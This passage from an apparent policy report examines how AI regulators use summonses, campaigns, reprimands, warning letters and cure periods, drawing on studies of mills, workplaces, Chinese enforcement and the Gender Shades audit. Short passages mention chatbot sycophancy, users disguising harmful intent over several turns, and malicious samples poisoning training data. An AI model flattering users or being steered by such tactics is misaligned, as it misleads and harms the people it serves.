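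The theory is about a sequence of escalating measures, but the experiment and the studies of mills and chemical plants compare single measures or general styles. Nielsen and Parker did examine how both regulators and firms acted, and mostly found that the sequence was missing. The research therefore gives fairly good reasons to think that credible penalties change behaviour, but much weaker reasons to think that a regulator gains by working up to them gradually.

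### What could carry over to AI providers

The finding most likely to apply to AI providers is that firms learn from what happens to their neighbours. Each authority had about nine mills on average, a small group of large companies that could easily watch one another, much like the leading AI providers. All of those providers should notice a penalty against one of them. But Shimshack and Ward looked for this effect only within each authority's territory, and a company may learn little from a fine in Italy about what South Korea will do.

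An average fine of $48,000 is negligible to a company with billions in revenue, and even for the mills the money probably mattered less than the prospect of more fines. The mills' fines also typically came more than five months after the violation, far sooner than a European privacy fine becomes final. A provider that sees a rival still contesting its fine after two model generations will be deterred less than the mills were.

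The lead-paint results don't apply well to the largest providers, which employ lawyers to follow the rules and already know that regulators are watching. They may apply well to the thousands of small developers who build apps on rented models. Like the contractors, many of these developers probably know little about the law and assume that nobody will check. For them, a mass mailing could be a cheap and useful step, provided that some inspections follow. According to Short and colleagues, scholars broadly agree that the likelihood of detection deters more than the size of the penalty, and the experiment fits that view. For AI, this favours spending on testing over raising the maximum fine.

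The evidence from chemical plants suggests that cooperation may serve a different purpose, which is to encourage AI providers to search for failures themselves. Regulators need providers to do this because much of what a regulator would like to know about a model is inside the company. The analogy is loose, though, because a plant manager who has dealt with the same state official for years is in a very different position from the legal department of a multinational. Plants owned by publicly traded companies also audited themselves less often than privately owned ones.

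Inconsistency between inspectors should be less of a problem in a market with a few large providers, because a small team of senior officials can handle every major case. Inconsistency between agencies and between countries will be a bigger problem, and van der Heijden notes that it can undermine a whole regime. The review also found firms that had the systems and procedures the law required but did not use them, or whose staff did not understand them. Monitoring kept these firms attentive more than the threat of sanctions did. An AI provider is in the same position if it has an impressive safety policy but has not tested its filter.

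AI regulators mostly lack an equivalent of the mills' monthly discharge report, which gave a number for each pollutant to compare with a legal limit. Without a similar measure of a chatbot's harmful answers, nobody could tell whether a fine had cut violations by two-thirds or not at all. There are also too few large providers for a randomized experiment with groups of 5,000, so the evidence about them has to come from individual cases, in which the regulator chose both the company and the measure.

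## What does a regulatory summons achieve in China?

Chinese officials have used the regulatory summons, or *yuetan*, on news websites, mayors and AI providers. They don't need a court order to issue one. Officials often combine it with other measures, so its own effect is hard to isolate. *Evaluation of the Policy Effect of China's Environmental Interview System* (2021) traces it to Hong Kong, where people nicknamed a tax review "coffee drinking".

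### From the meeting to the penalties

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, set out its summons procedure for companies that publish news online in 2015. It had already tried the method, and MLex's *China's Internet regulator publishes rules on handling online news service providers* (2015) noted that the trial summonses led companies to correct illegal practices. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services* lists the rules as still valid. For serious violations, officials meet the person in charge, give a warning, point out the problems and order corrections. Chinascope's *China Tightens Internet Censorship by Interviewing Internet Companies* adds that this person is the company's head or editor-in-chief. The regulator can summon a company for neglecting complaints from the public, for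 example, or for making illegitimate profits from publishing or deleting news.

Most chatbots are not news services, so officials usually need another legal basis to summon an AI provider, and the Cybersecurity Law has a broad one. When provincial or national authorities find a sizeable security risk, or an incident occurs, they may summon the legal representative or main person in charge of the company running the network or online service. The company must then make the changes they require. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes a similar power in the rules on AI companions that took effect in July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration, the police ministry and other agencies can summon a provider over a significant safety risk or an incident, and the provider must fix the problem and cooperate with inspections. Under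 either power, officials can act on a risk without first finding that the provider broke a rule.

The penalty for refusing to make the changes depends on the law. Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, officials first apply the penalties in other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws set none, officials can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The companion rules follow the same sequence and add fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms someone's life or health. They also let officials stop a service from registering new users as part of the first correction order, before the provider has refused to comply.

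Even the maximum fine under the amended Cybersecurity Law, 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) in the gravest cases, would be trivial for a company like ByteDance, which owns TikTok. A large provider therefore has much more to fear from losing a service than from paying a fine. Its managers also have reason to take a summons seriously, because officials can penalise them individually. Chinese regulators have the severe last resort that responsive regulation calls for, but for the largest companies the fines hardly count as an intermediate sanction.

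### The cases before the campaign

Several of the cases concern labels. Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content* (2025) describes rules that have required both explicit and implicit labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The explicit labels are for the audience, while the implicit ones are hidden in a file's metadata so that officials can trace who is responsible. The regulator is concerned that fabricated images, voices and videos could mislead the public and help fraudsters. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) puts the number of AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025 at more than two billion, 14 times as many as the year before.

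Enforcement began with smaller targets. In November 2025 the Cyberspace Administration issued warnings and correction orders to mobile apps over missing labels and had some removed from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) reports that in December local officials in Chongqing gave an AI platform a deadline for repairs and formally warned the responsible staff after the platform's chat function produced prohibited material. In February 2026 the authorities penalised 13,421 user accounts for posting unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026).

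In March, the internet regulator in Wuxi, a city in Jiangsu province, summoned a local company after finding that it had neither registered its generative AI application nor carried out the required safety evaluations, according to MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026). The company had a fairly clear way to comply, by registering the application and submitting an evaluation. But the report did not name the company or give an outcome, so customers and researchers could not check whether it complied.

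On 28 April the Cyberspace Administration announced action against three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying (known abroad as CapCut), the character-chat app Maoxiang, and the image and video generator Jimeng. Inspectors had found that none of the three labelled AI-generated content effectively. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that local authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties" on the people responsible. Reuters noted that the regulator did not explain what those penalties were.

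The targets range from small apps and individual accounts to one of the country's largest technology companies, which looks like escalation across the industry. Escalation against ByteDance itself is harder to see because the regulator announced the summons, the order, the warnings and the personal penalties together. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company had already ignored a quiet request, and any improvement that followed could have come from any of the four measures.

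Labeling is one of the easier AI duties to verify. A journalist could export a clip from Jianying and look for the visible label, and a programmer could inspect the metadata. Nobody outside the regulator appears to have published such a test of the three products since the summons. The public knows only that officials demanded a correction, and even formal compliance would require ByteDance to announce or file one.

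### A campaign with a calendar

Two days after the ByteDance announcement, the Cyberspace Administration opened a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists disinformation, violations of children's rights and distorted versions of classic literature among the targets, along with the registration and safety review of large models. The campaign is part of a series called Qinglang ("clear and bright"), which The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* describes as annual. The previous year's AI campaign also started in April.

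The regulator reported the results of the first phase on 6 July. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) says that over 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other AI products were dealt with, over 6 million items of content were removed and 26,000 accounts were penalised. In the first phase of the 2025 campaign, officials had dealt with about 3,500 products, 960,000 items and 3,700 accounts, according to CGTN (2025). The increase could mean that violations became more common, that officials looked harder or that platforms deleted more to be safe. Without an estimate of how much prohibited material remained, readers cannot tell from either set of totals whether compliance improved.

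Judging by Shanghai's figures, platforms seem to have done much of the cleanup themselves. Between 13 May and 26 June, Shanghai officials told 17 large platforms to review their own services, and together they removed or blocked more than 4.87 million items and shut over 18,000 accounts, according to MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026). If the city and the national regulator counted in the same way, Shanghai accounted for about four-fifths of the national removals.

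In its July statement, the regulator also named Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu and DeepSeek as examples of good conduct. It did not accuse them of violations or disclose any orders it had given them. Huawei had added a check for registration and labels to its app store. Alibaba had improved how it blocked keywords and matched content against digital fingerprints of known violations. Zhipu had built a model to catch users who disguise their intentions over several turns of a conversation. Xiyu, which MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) identifies as MiniMax, was blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software. DeepSeek had added software to detect anomalies while it collected and prepared data, to keep malicious samples from secretly influencing its models.

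Praising good performers resembles Braithwaite's pyramid of supports. But the regulator published no measurements with the praise, such as how many phishing requests Xiyu's system stopped before and after the change. Outsiders can also hardly test DeepSeek's improvement, because it happens before training. All five changes therefore count as formal compliance so far. Some provincial offices seem able to go further. Zhejiang's corrective measures included frequent regression tests, which rerun the same checks after a system changes, and Guangdong's officials combined summonses with technical patrols, manual review and visits to companies. If officials ran such tests and published the results, they could verify compliance without new powers.

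The regulator made similar announcements in the campaign's second phase. In September it reported that the makers of the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and outputs, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The regulator also described platforms whose AI agents had sexually explicit cover images, profiles or dialogue. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports that those refusing to correct such problems would face warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

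Public figures on registration allow a rough before-and-after comparison. A provider whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must file it with the Cyberspace Administration. A developer that only calls a model already on file registers the app with a local office instead. The table combines figures from TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The July–August row is the difference between the two sets of totals.

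| Period in 2026 | New services filed | New apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| May–June | 120 | 68 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 |

App registrations more than tripled while filings hardly changed. We would expect this if the campaign had frightened small developers who, like the Wuxi company, had not registered. Large providers already knew the rule and had less reason to change. But a boom in new apps or faster processing by local offices could also explain the pattern. Registration is also only formal compliance. An app already on the market must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number, so a user can at least see whether the developer has claimed to comply.

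In a campaign, unlike in responsive regulation, the regulator puts more pressure on the whole industry from a date it has chosen and eases off when the campaign ends, however each firm has behaved. A platform in Shanghai that had removed every prohibited item by April could still have received an order to search its service in May. A careless provider can predict the timing of the next campaign from the previous year's and put off expensive work until then. A fixed calendar therefore weakens the incentive that tit-for-tat gives firms to behave well all year.

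Campaigns also have advantages. They let a regulator reach thousands of small developers, too many to follow individually, and warn them that regulators are watching. That kind of warning led some of the uncertified Californian contractors to apply. Chinese officials also respond to individual firms, both during campaigns and between them. They had acted in Chongqing and Wuxi before the April launch, and during the second phase Guangdong's office pressed several apps individually to correct violations. In a related drive to label staged short videos, the Cyberspace Administration told local offices in July to summon some small and medium-sized platforms that had not enforced the labels strictly, as Beijing News' *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026) reported. The timing of campaigns thus determines when most Chinese firms feel pressure, and their conduct affects what happens to them afterwards.

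### What summonses did to air pollution

Better evidence about summonses comes from environmental policy, where officials usually summon city leaders. In 2014 China's environment ministry formally proposed calling in local leaders who had neglected pollution. Dialogue Earth's *Mayors try to improve air quality following summons to Beijing* described mayors taking drastic action after these meetings, and the air suddenly improving. It compared the results to "APEC blue", a sarcastic name for the unusually clear skies over Beijing during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

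The 2021 paper *Evaluation of the Policy Effect of China's Environmental Interview System* tested this impression on 48 cities summoned between 2014 and 2020, each paired with a nearby city that had similar air quality beforehand. It used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump in the data around a cutoff. Air quality in most of the summoned cities improved significantly within ten days, before their governments had submitted a plan. The overall pollution index, fine and coarse particles, and nitrogen dioxide all fell significantly over windows of two, four, six and eight weeks on either side of the cutoff. Over 26 weeks, the estimates still pointed towards cleaner air but were no longer statistically significant. The paper concluded that cities had made an emergency effort but did not sustain it.

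The short-term result is weaker than it looks. The researchers searched each city's data for the day on which the air improved, instead of using the date of the meeting as the cutoff. Pollution varies from day to day, so such a search will find improvements even where the meeting had no effect. The neighbouring cities showed no significant change, but the comparison is fair only if the researchers searched their data in the same way. The study did check whether cities had falsified readings to get just under the official limit for good air, and the improvement remained after the researchers removed readings near that limit.

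Puzzlingly, air quality improved slightly more in cities whose officials were summoned over other problems than in cities whose officials were summoned over air pollution. A frightened city government might clean up everything at once, but an artefact of the method could produce the same result. Earlier work by Shi and colleagues, which the study cites, had found the opposite, with significant effects only where the summons concerned air.

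The long-term effect is also open to dispute. *Recentralization and the long-lasting effect of campaign-style enforcement* examined environmental summonses from 2014 to 2016 and found that their effect could last beyond the short term when the central government held real as well as formal authority. This makes sense if officials comply as long as they think their superiors can check on them. *From Dialogue to Action* argues that the effect may also spread, because firms in cities without a summons may copy the environmental spending of similar firms nearby, much as American paper mills improved when regulators fined a neighbour.

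The effect of a summons could last longer or shorter for AI providers than for mayors. A city can clean its air for a month by closing factories, but it loses jobs and tax revenue every day, so the pressure to reopen them is constant. Once ByteDance has built a working label into Jianying, keeping it costs very little. Better filtering of harmful conversations is more like closing factories, because the company must keep paying reviewers and updating the system as users find ways round it. The filtering may therefore lapse once officials turn to something else.

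Cities also had monitors that reported pollution every day. Without continuous measurement, nobody would notice an improvement fading after eight weeks. The improvements were clearest for particles. The study's researchers thought officials had concentrated on particles because their superiors assessed them on particle levels. An AI provider might likewise fix whatever inspectors check and neglect the rest.

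### The companion apps

Companies that fear suspension enough may stop doing things the law allows. The withdrawal of Chinese AI companions in 2026 is a possible example. These services simulate a friend, a romantic partner or a dead relative in ongoing conversation. The Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies published rules for them on 10 April, to take effect on 15 July. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen moved to shut down their customisable agents before that date, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*, and Tencent also withdrew companion services.

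The companies went further than the explicit ban required when they closed features to adults as well, because the rules prohibit virtual partners and family members only for minors. Adults may still have them if the service makes clear that they are talking to an AI, lets them leave easily and doesn't manipulate their emotions. For users who show signs of addiction, the service must also display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. A provider must assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month.

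The fines are too small to explain the withdrawals, but fear of suspension could. Doubao and Qwen are general assistants with enormous numbers of users, and a scandal over a virtual boyfriend could endanger the whole product. The wording of the rules adds to that risk. They forbid providers to cater excessively to users of any age or to induce emotional dependency in them, and a popular companion app would struggle to prove that it does neither. An age check also could not catch every teenager.

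But ordinary business reasons could also explain them. The rules require age checks, parental controls, encryption and a way to contact a guardian or emergency contact when someone seems suicidal, and a company might well decide that a minor chatbot feature did not justify the work. ByteDance also did not leave the market altogether. Stanciuc reports that it steered users towards a separate app for AI characters and stories. That description fits Maoxiang, one of the products the regulator had acted against in April. Moving companions out of the main assistant would protect Doubao while keeping some of the business.

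Providers can still get approval for a service that offers human-like interaction. The Cyberspace Administration counted one among the 133 services that completed filing in September and October. Few companies seem to have taken this lawful route so soon, which is some evidence of over-compliance. A comparison with small companion apps, whose owners have no major chatbot that could be suspended, would help to separate fear of suspension from the burden of complying. The withdrawals also followed a general rule that gave three months' notice, so they are better evidence about the threat of severe measures than about the summons itself.

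The regulator had serious reasons to act, as it wanted to prevent emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable people. The Associated Press' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who thought the government had a strong incentive to tighten the rules given the psychological risks seen in the United States, where some young people had killed themselves after talking to AI companions. Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance, saw the rules as an attempt to balance the interests of providers, users and the guardians of children. These arguments are strongest for minors. For adults, the case for reminders and crisis intervention is much stronger than the case for withdrawing the service, which the rules did not require.

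Users also felt the loss. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She told the Associated Press that she cried for days after the service closed and that she never got to say goodbye. Other users deleted the companies' apps in protest or organised phone campaigns, and Stanciuc reports that some suspected the government of trying to raise the birth rate.

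The rules address part of this harm by requiring advance notice of a closure where possible and giving users a way to copy their conversations. Some users tried to upload their old chats to other services and rebuild the relationship there. Latham & Watkins think the companion rules probably don't apply to providers outside China, so users who rebuild a companion on a foreign service may lose the rules' protections.

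## When do public warnings and reprimands change what a provider does?

Public criticism can change a company even when it costs the company no money. Fisse and Braithwaite (1983), in *Impact of Publicity on Corporate Offenders*, studied 17 multinational companies that had been through publicity crises over alleged wrongdoing, mainly by interviewing people who worked there. Only a few crises had hurt the companies financially, but executives described lost prestige, low morale, distraction from their work and humiliation in the witness box. Every case led to some worthwhile reform, though it was often piecemeal. Courts had convicted in only five of the cases.

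The sample can't show how often publicity works, because it consists of companies whose troubles had already become a crisis. Most official reprimands get much less attention. Executives may also prefer to say they acted to protect the company's reputation. Even so, Ayres and Braithwaite drew on this research to argue that bad publicity can serve as the punishment in a tit-for-tat strategy. That would be useful against AI providers, because a regulator can publish a reprimand long before a fine becomes final.

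### How publicity works

A public reprimand hurts a company's reputation. It can also be a signal to other firms, as fines were among American paper mills, because they learn what the regulator is looking for and that it is willing to act.

Publicity also informs people who have some power over the company. Users can leave, investors can sell their shares, business customers can ask for contract changes, and injured people can cite an official finding in a lawsuit. These reactions may matter a great deal to a manager who doesn't care what officials think.

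How investors react depends on who was harmed. VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets* describes a study of companies that British financial regulators punished between 2001 and 2011. The regulators announced each case only once, after they had established misconduct and set the penalty, so the researchers could measure the market's reaction to all the news at once. On average, a company's market value fell by nine times the penalty, but only when the company had wronged its own customers or investors. When the victims were outsiders, the announcement had no effect on the share price.

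If AI providers are similar, a reprimand should hurt a company whose chatbot misleads paying customers more than one whose image generator lets customers make sexual pictures of strangers, because the strangers have no subscription to cancel. Regulators would then need fines or restrictions most when a provider's users are content with what it does.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The best evidence on publicity as a signal comes from American workplaces. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which began issuing press releases about serious offenders in 2009. OSHA's regional offices were supposed to publicise any case with a penalty above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region (American Economic Association, *Regulation by shaming*, 2020).

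The cutoff allowed a fair comparison. A workplace with a $39,000 penalty probably has much the same safety problems as one with a $41,000 penalty, but the second was more likely to appear in a press release. If inspectors later find fewer violations at workplaces near the second than at those near the first, the likely reason is the publicity. Johnson checked that workplaces just above and just below the cutoff had similar inspection records and were about equally likely to have a union.

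Regional offices did not follow the rule strictly, so a penalty above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Later inspections of workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres found 0.40 fewer violations on average. If the press releases caused that whole difference, each one reduced violations by about 1.7 per inspection (0.40 ÷ 0.24), a 73 percent fall from the usual 2.3.

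The margin of error for that figure runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, so the true effect could be much smaller. But the finding holds up well in Johnson's online appendix, where the estimated effect is about 0.7 fewer violations when the circle is widened to 50 kilometres, and neighbours were still doing better two to three years later. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

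The neighbours' violations of other safety rules fell by the same number as their violations of the rules named in the publicised case. Within ten kilometres, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection where unions were common, but made practically no difference where they were rare. Johnson concluded that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from their workers.

OSHA had fined the workplaces on both sides of the cutoff, so the study measures what publicity adds to a fine of around $40,000. It gives AI regulators little evidence about publicity that replaces a fine. The evidence on the publicised workplaces themselves is weaker. They had fewer violations in later inspections, but the reduction was no longer clear when Johnson left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents.

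Publicity with no penalty attached had less effect in another study. Since 2011 the US Department of Education has published lists of the colleges with the steepest price rises. In *Name and Shame*, Baker compared colleges just above and just below the cutoff for these lists and found that being listed had no consistent effect on affordability or enrolment. The lists evidently did not deter enough prospective students to put pressure on colleges.

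It isn't obvious who would put pressure on AI providers the way unions do on employers. A single user has little bargaining power, but a bank that has built its customer service on a provider's model has plenty, and so do researchers the provider can't easily replace. A regulator that wants its reprimands to change what a provider does should include the product version, the test and the failure rate, so that these customers and researchers can use them in bargaining.

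### Named and unnamed face-analysis companies

One early AI audit did give customers that kind of detail. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++), all made many more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017, in a paper that didn't name them, and named them publicly in February 2018.

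*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
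| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of publication, and IBM did so in 66 days. This is a rare case of verified compliance, because an outsider tested the products before and after the criticism. The follow-up was also useful because its results differed from IBM's own. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent.

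The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. Three companies is also a very small sample, and face analysis was getting better anyway. But the largest gains were for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had drawn attention to, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. The audit probably at least made the work a higher priority for them.

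The improvement may also have been narrow. A later US government study tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

No regulator was involved and the researchers could not fine anybody, but they named several competitors at once, so a company that did nothing risked looking worse than its rivals. They also used a number that anyone could understand. Fixing the fault made the products more accurate overall, which customers wanted anyway. Publicity will be less effective when users enjoy the fault, such as a chatbot's flattery.

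### Reprimands in place of fines

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has tried using reprimands in place of fines, mostly for public bodies. In an open letter, the ICO (2022) announced a two-year trial in which it would fine public bodies only in the most serious cases and publish more reprimands. It argued that a fine on a hospital or council comes out of the budget for services, so the victims of a data breach get punished twice.

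The ICO issued about 77 reprimands during the two-year trial, 54 percent more than in the previous two years, and 60 of them went to public organisations. Some replaced large fines. The Department for Education, for example, received a reprimand instead of a £10 million fine for failing to look after children's data properly, according to the ICO's *Providing certainty on how we enforce the laws we regulate*. Public bodies paid £1.2 million in fines during the trial. They could otherwise have paid £23.2 million, according to the ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024).

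The review found that reprimands worked best on organisations that took notice of them. In central government, where the ICO also met senior officials regularly, 16 of the 22 data protection officers who answered a survey said they frequently read the published reprimands. Nearly half reported new or improved processes because of the trial. The Department for Work and Pensions changed its procedures after a breach at a different organisation, and other departments then copied some of the changes. Johnson found the same kind of effect among neighbouring workplaces.

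Elsewhere in the public sector, fewer people knew about the reprimands. Each one on the ICO's website had between 345 and 2,790 views over a period of up to 17 months. Several data protection officers said it had become harder to argue for resources once fines were less of a threat. Some organisations gave data protection a lower priority, and parts of the public sector believed for a while that the ICO had stopped regulating them.

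These results come from a small survey, interviews and workshops, mostly with people who work in data protection. The review was carried out by ICO staff who had not worked on the trial. They did not measure whether personal data became safer, and did not expect to be able to link trends in complaints or breaches to the trial. The review is therefore decent evidence that reprimands get officials' attention, but it provides little evidence about what happened to the data.

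The ICO has kept its public sector approach. *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025) announced a clearer definition of which organisations the approach covers and when they can still expect a fine. The current policy, *Public sector approach*, lets officials reduce a public body's fine or leave it unchanged, provided the amount is still effective and dissuasive.

Not much of this applies to AI providers. The ICO can take a complaint about a government department to Parliament, and it says such measures often achieve more than a fine, but it has no equivalent for a company in San Francisco. The main argument against fines doesn't apply either, because a fine on a provider comes out of shareholders' money rather than public funds. Unlike people dealing with a tax office, though, a provider's customers can go elsewhere.

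### Guidance, letters and time to comply

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no fines. It allows the government to investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, give companies guidance and advice, and inform the public about what it found. Companies are expected to cooperate but face no penalty under the Act if they refuse. Other Japanese laws, including those on privacy and copyright, still carry penalties.

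In an early example of Japan's approach, the government asked OpenAI in October 2025 to stop its video generator Sora 2 from infringing the copyright in Japanese characters. After complaints in several countries, OpenAI had already promised rights holders more control over how the product used their characters, so it is hard to tell what the request added. Japan's AI Act remains in force and still carries no fines. It is likely to work best on companies that want to stay on good terms with Japanese ministries and business partners, as most large providers do.

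American state attorneys general also make public requests, but they can sue if a company ignores the request. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, about the harm that chatbots could do to children and other users. One concern was sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters users or agrees with them to win their approval. The letter asked each company to commit to a long list of safeguards by 16 January 2026 (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Warning Letter from 42 State Attorneys General to Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI*, 2025, which lists the recipients). The attorneys general also wanted meetings with the companies, according to Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs in face of Trump EO*.

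The letter created no new duties. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) explains that it relied on existing state laws, such as those that require companies to warn users of risks and prohibit them from marketing defective products. But a company that has received such a letter will find it hard to claim in court that it did not know about the danger.

Some of the safeguards the attorneys general requested would let outsiders check the others. 9to5Mac reports that they asked for independent audits, public logs of harmful incidents, and notices to users who had been exposed to dangerous content. A provider that agreed to all of this would give up much of its control over what the public learns, whereas replying with only a list of existing safety policies would be formal compliance at best.

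Florida, which had signed the December letter, later asked a court to block ChatGPT, and in January a group of attorneys general wrote to xAI about its chatbot Grok. These actions show that a provider would be unwise to assume such letters have no consequences. It is still unclear whether the December letter failed, because the companies may have changed other things in response to it.

Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions gives companies a warning before a penalty. After the attorney general notifies a company of a violation, it has 60 days to fix the violation and avoid the penalty. The law takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has yet seen how companies use the 60 days.

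Cure periods make sense for developers that break a rule by mistake, because they will usually fix the problem once they hear about it, and the state saves the cost of a lawsuit. But cure periods create poor incentives for a company that breaks the rule on purpose. In the earlier illustration, a provider earned 5 a week by cheating, 3 by cooperating and 1 under sanctions. With a guaranteed right to cure, it can cheat until the notice arrives, keep cheating for most of the 60 days, and then go back to earning 3. Because it never falls to 1, it always earns more than an honest competitor, however much it values future earnings. The 60 days alone earn it about 17 more than cooperating would.

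A legislature can fix this by letting each company avoid a penalty only once by correcting a violation, by making the company give back what it earned from the violation, or by publishing the notice. Publishing the notice is the easiest of the three, and it lets other firms and users know right away, while the company can still avoid a penalty.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but the government said it would not fine any company until at least January 2027 and would help companies comply in the meantime. A grace period like this is reasonable for a new law whose details companies are still working out, but it gives them a reason to wait until the last month, as the calendar of Chinese campaigns does. Even after the delay, a large provider will probably worry more about being named than about being fined, because the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000.

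### When publicity fails

A few providers might welcome a reprimand. If a company advertises its chatbot as uncensored, government criticism may attract the customers it wants. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI products, but public pressure has not always changed providers' behavior enough to satisfy regulators. Sun reports that Brazilian authorities made public recommendations to X over sexual deepfakes made with Grok and concluded in February 2026 that X's corrective measures were insufficient.

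A regulator can respond by addressing app stores, advertisers and companies that build on the model, rather than the provider's fans. These businesses have their own reputations to protect and may not want the bad publicity. If that doesn't work either, the regulator has at least learned with little effort that it needs a stronger measure, and it can escalate without issuing a second reprimand.

Public criticism can also show people how to exploit a fault, for example if an official explains exactly how to get a chatbot to produce forbidden images. *Gender Shades* adopted a practice from computer security, in which people who find a flaw tell the company privately and publish after a set time. This gives the company a chance to fix the product without letting it delay publication indefinitely.

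Repeated reprimands lose their force if nothing follows them. One organisation interviewed for the ICO's review said this about overuse, and the officers who struggled to get resources had seen it inside their own organisations. Public criticism is also a penalty in China, but providers there know that suspension may follow. A common counterargument is that a regulator needs to carry out its threats only occasionally. In the ICO's trial, four fines were enough for one official to remark that the risk of being fined was "still there". Japan's government can't threaten penalties under the AI Promotion Act, so it has to rely on its other laws.

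Deciding how to act is harder when the facts are still in dispute. In October 2023 the ICO announced a preliminary notice against Snap over My AI, a chatbot in Snapchat, which had 21 million monthly users in Britain. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) said that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks before launch, particularly those to children, but cautioned against concluding that Snap had broken the law. According to Pinsent Masons, the ICO was planning an order that would have prevented the use of My AI.

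Less than seven weeks later, Snap had a much more thorough risk assessment. In its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), the ICO accepted this version and found no infringement. Boardman points out in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs* that this differed from the provisional conclusions. The ICO had judged the new assessment rather than the one it had criticised, so the outcome doesn't settle whether Snap had been in the wrong at the start. By then, anyone who had read only the first announcement had had a worse impression of Snap for eight months.

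The early notice still had benefits. Snap quickly improved its risk assessment, parents learned of a possible risk while their children were using the product, and the ICO (2024) could call the case a "warning shot for industry". However, the threatened order probably did more than the publicity to make Snap act quickly. The public decision is also poor evidence of how My AI answered teenagers afterwards, because it concerns the risk assessment.

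Some lawyers object that a reprimand can damage an organisation that has no right to appeal to a tribunal. The ICO replies that organisations can comment before it issues a reprimand and can ask a court for judicial review. These protections are worth having, but a court can't undo the publicity. During the years covered by the share-price study, British financial regulators avoided this problem by announcing nothing until a case was over. That is fairer to the company, but people keep using the product without knowing about the risk. For a chatbot used by millions of teenagers, early publication seems defensible if the regulator states clearly what it has not yet established, publishes the company's response alongside, and gives the final result as much prominence as the accusation.

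## What happens when an AI service is suspended?

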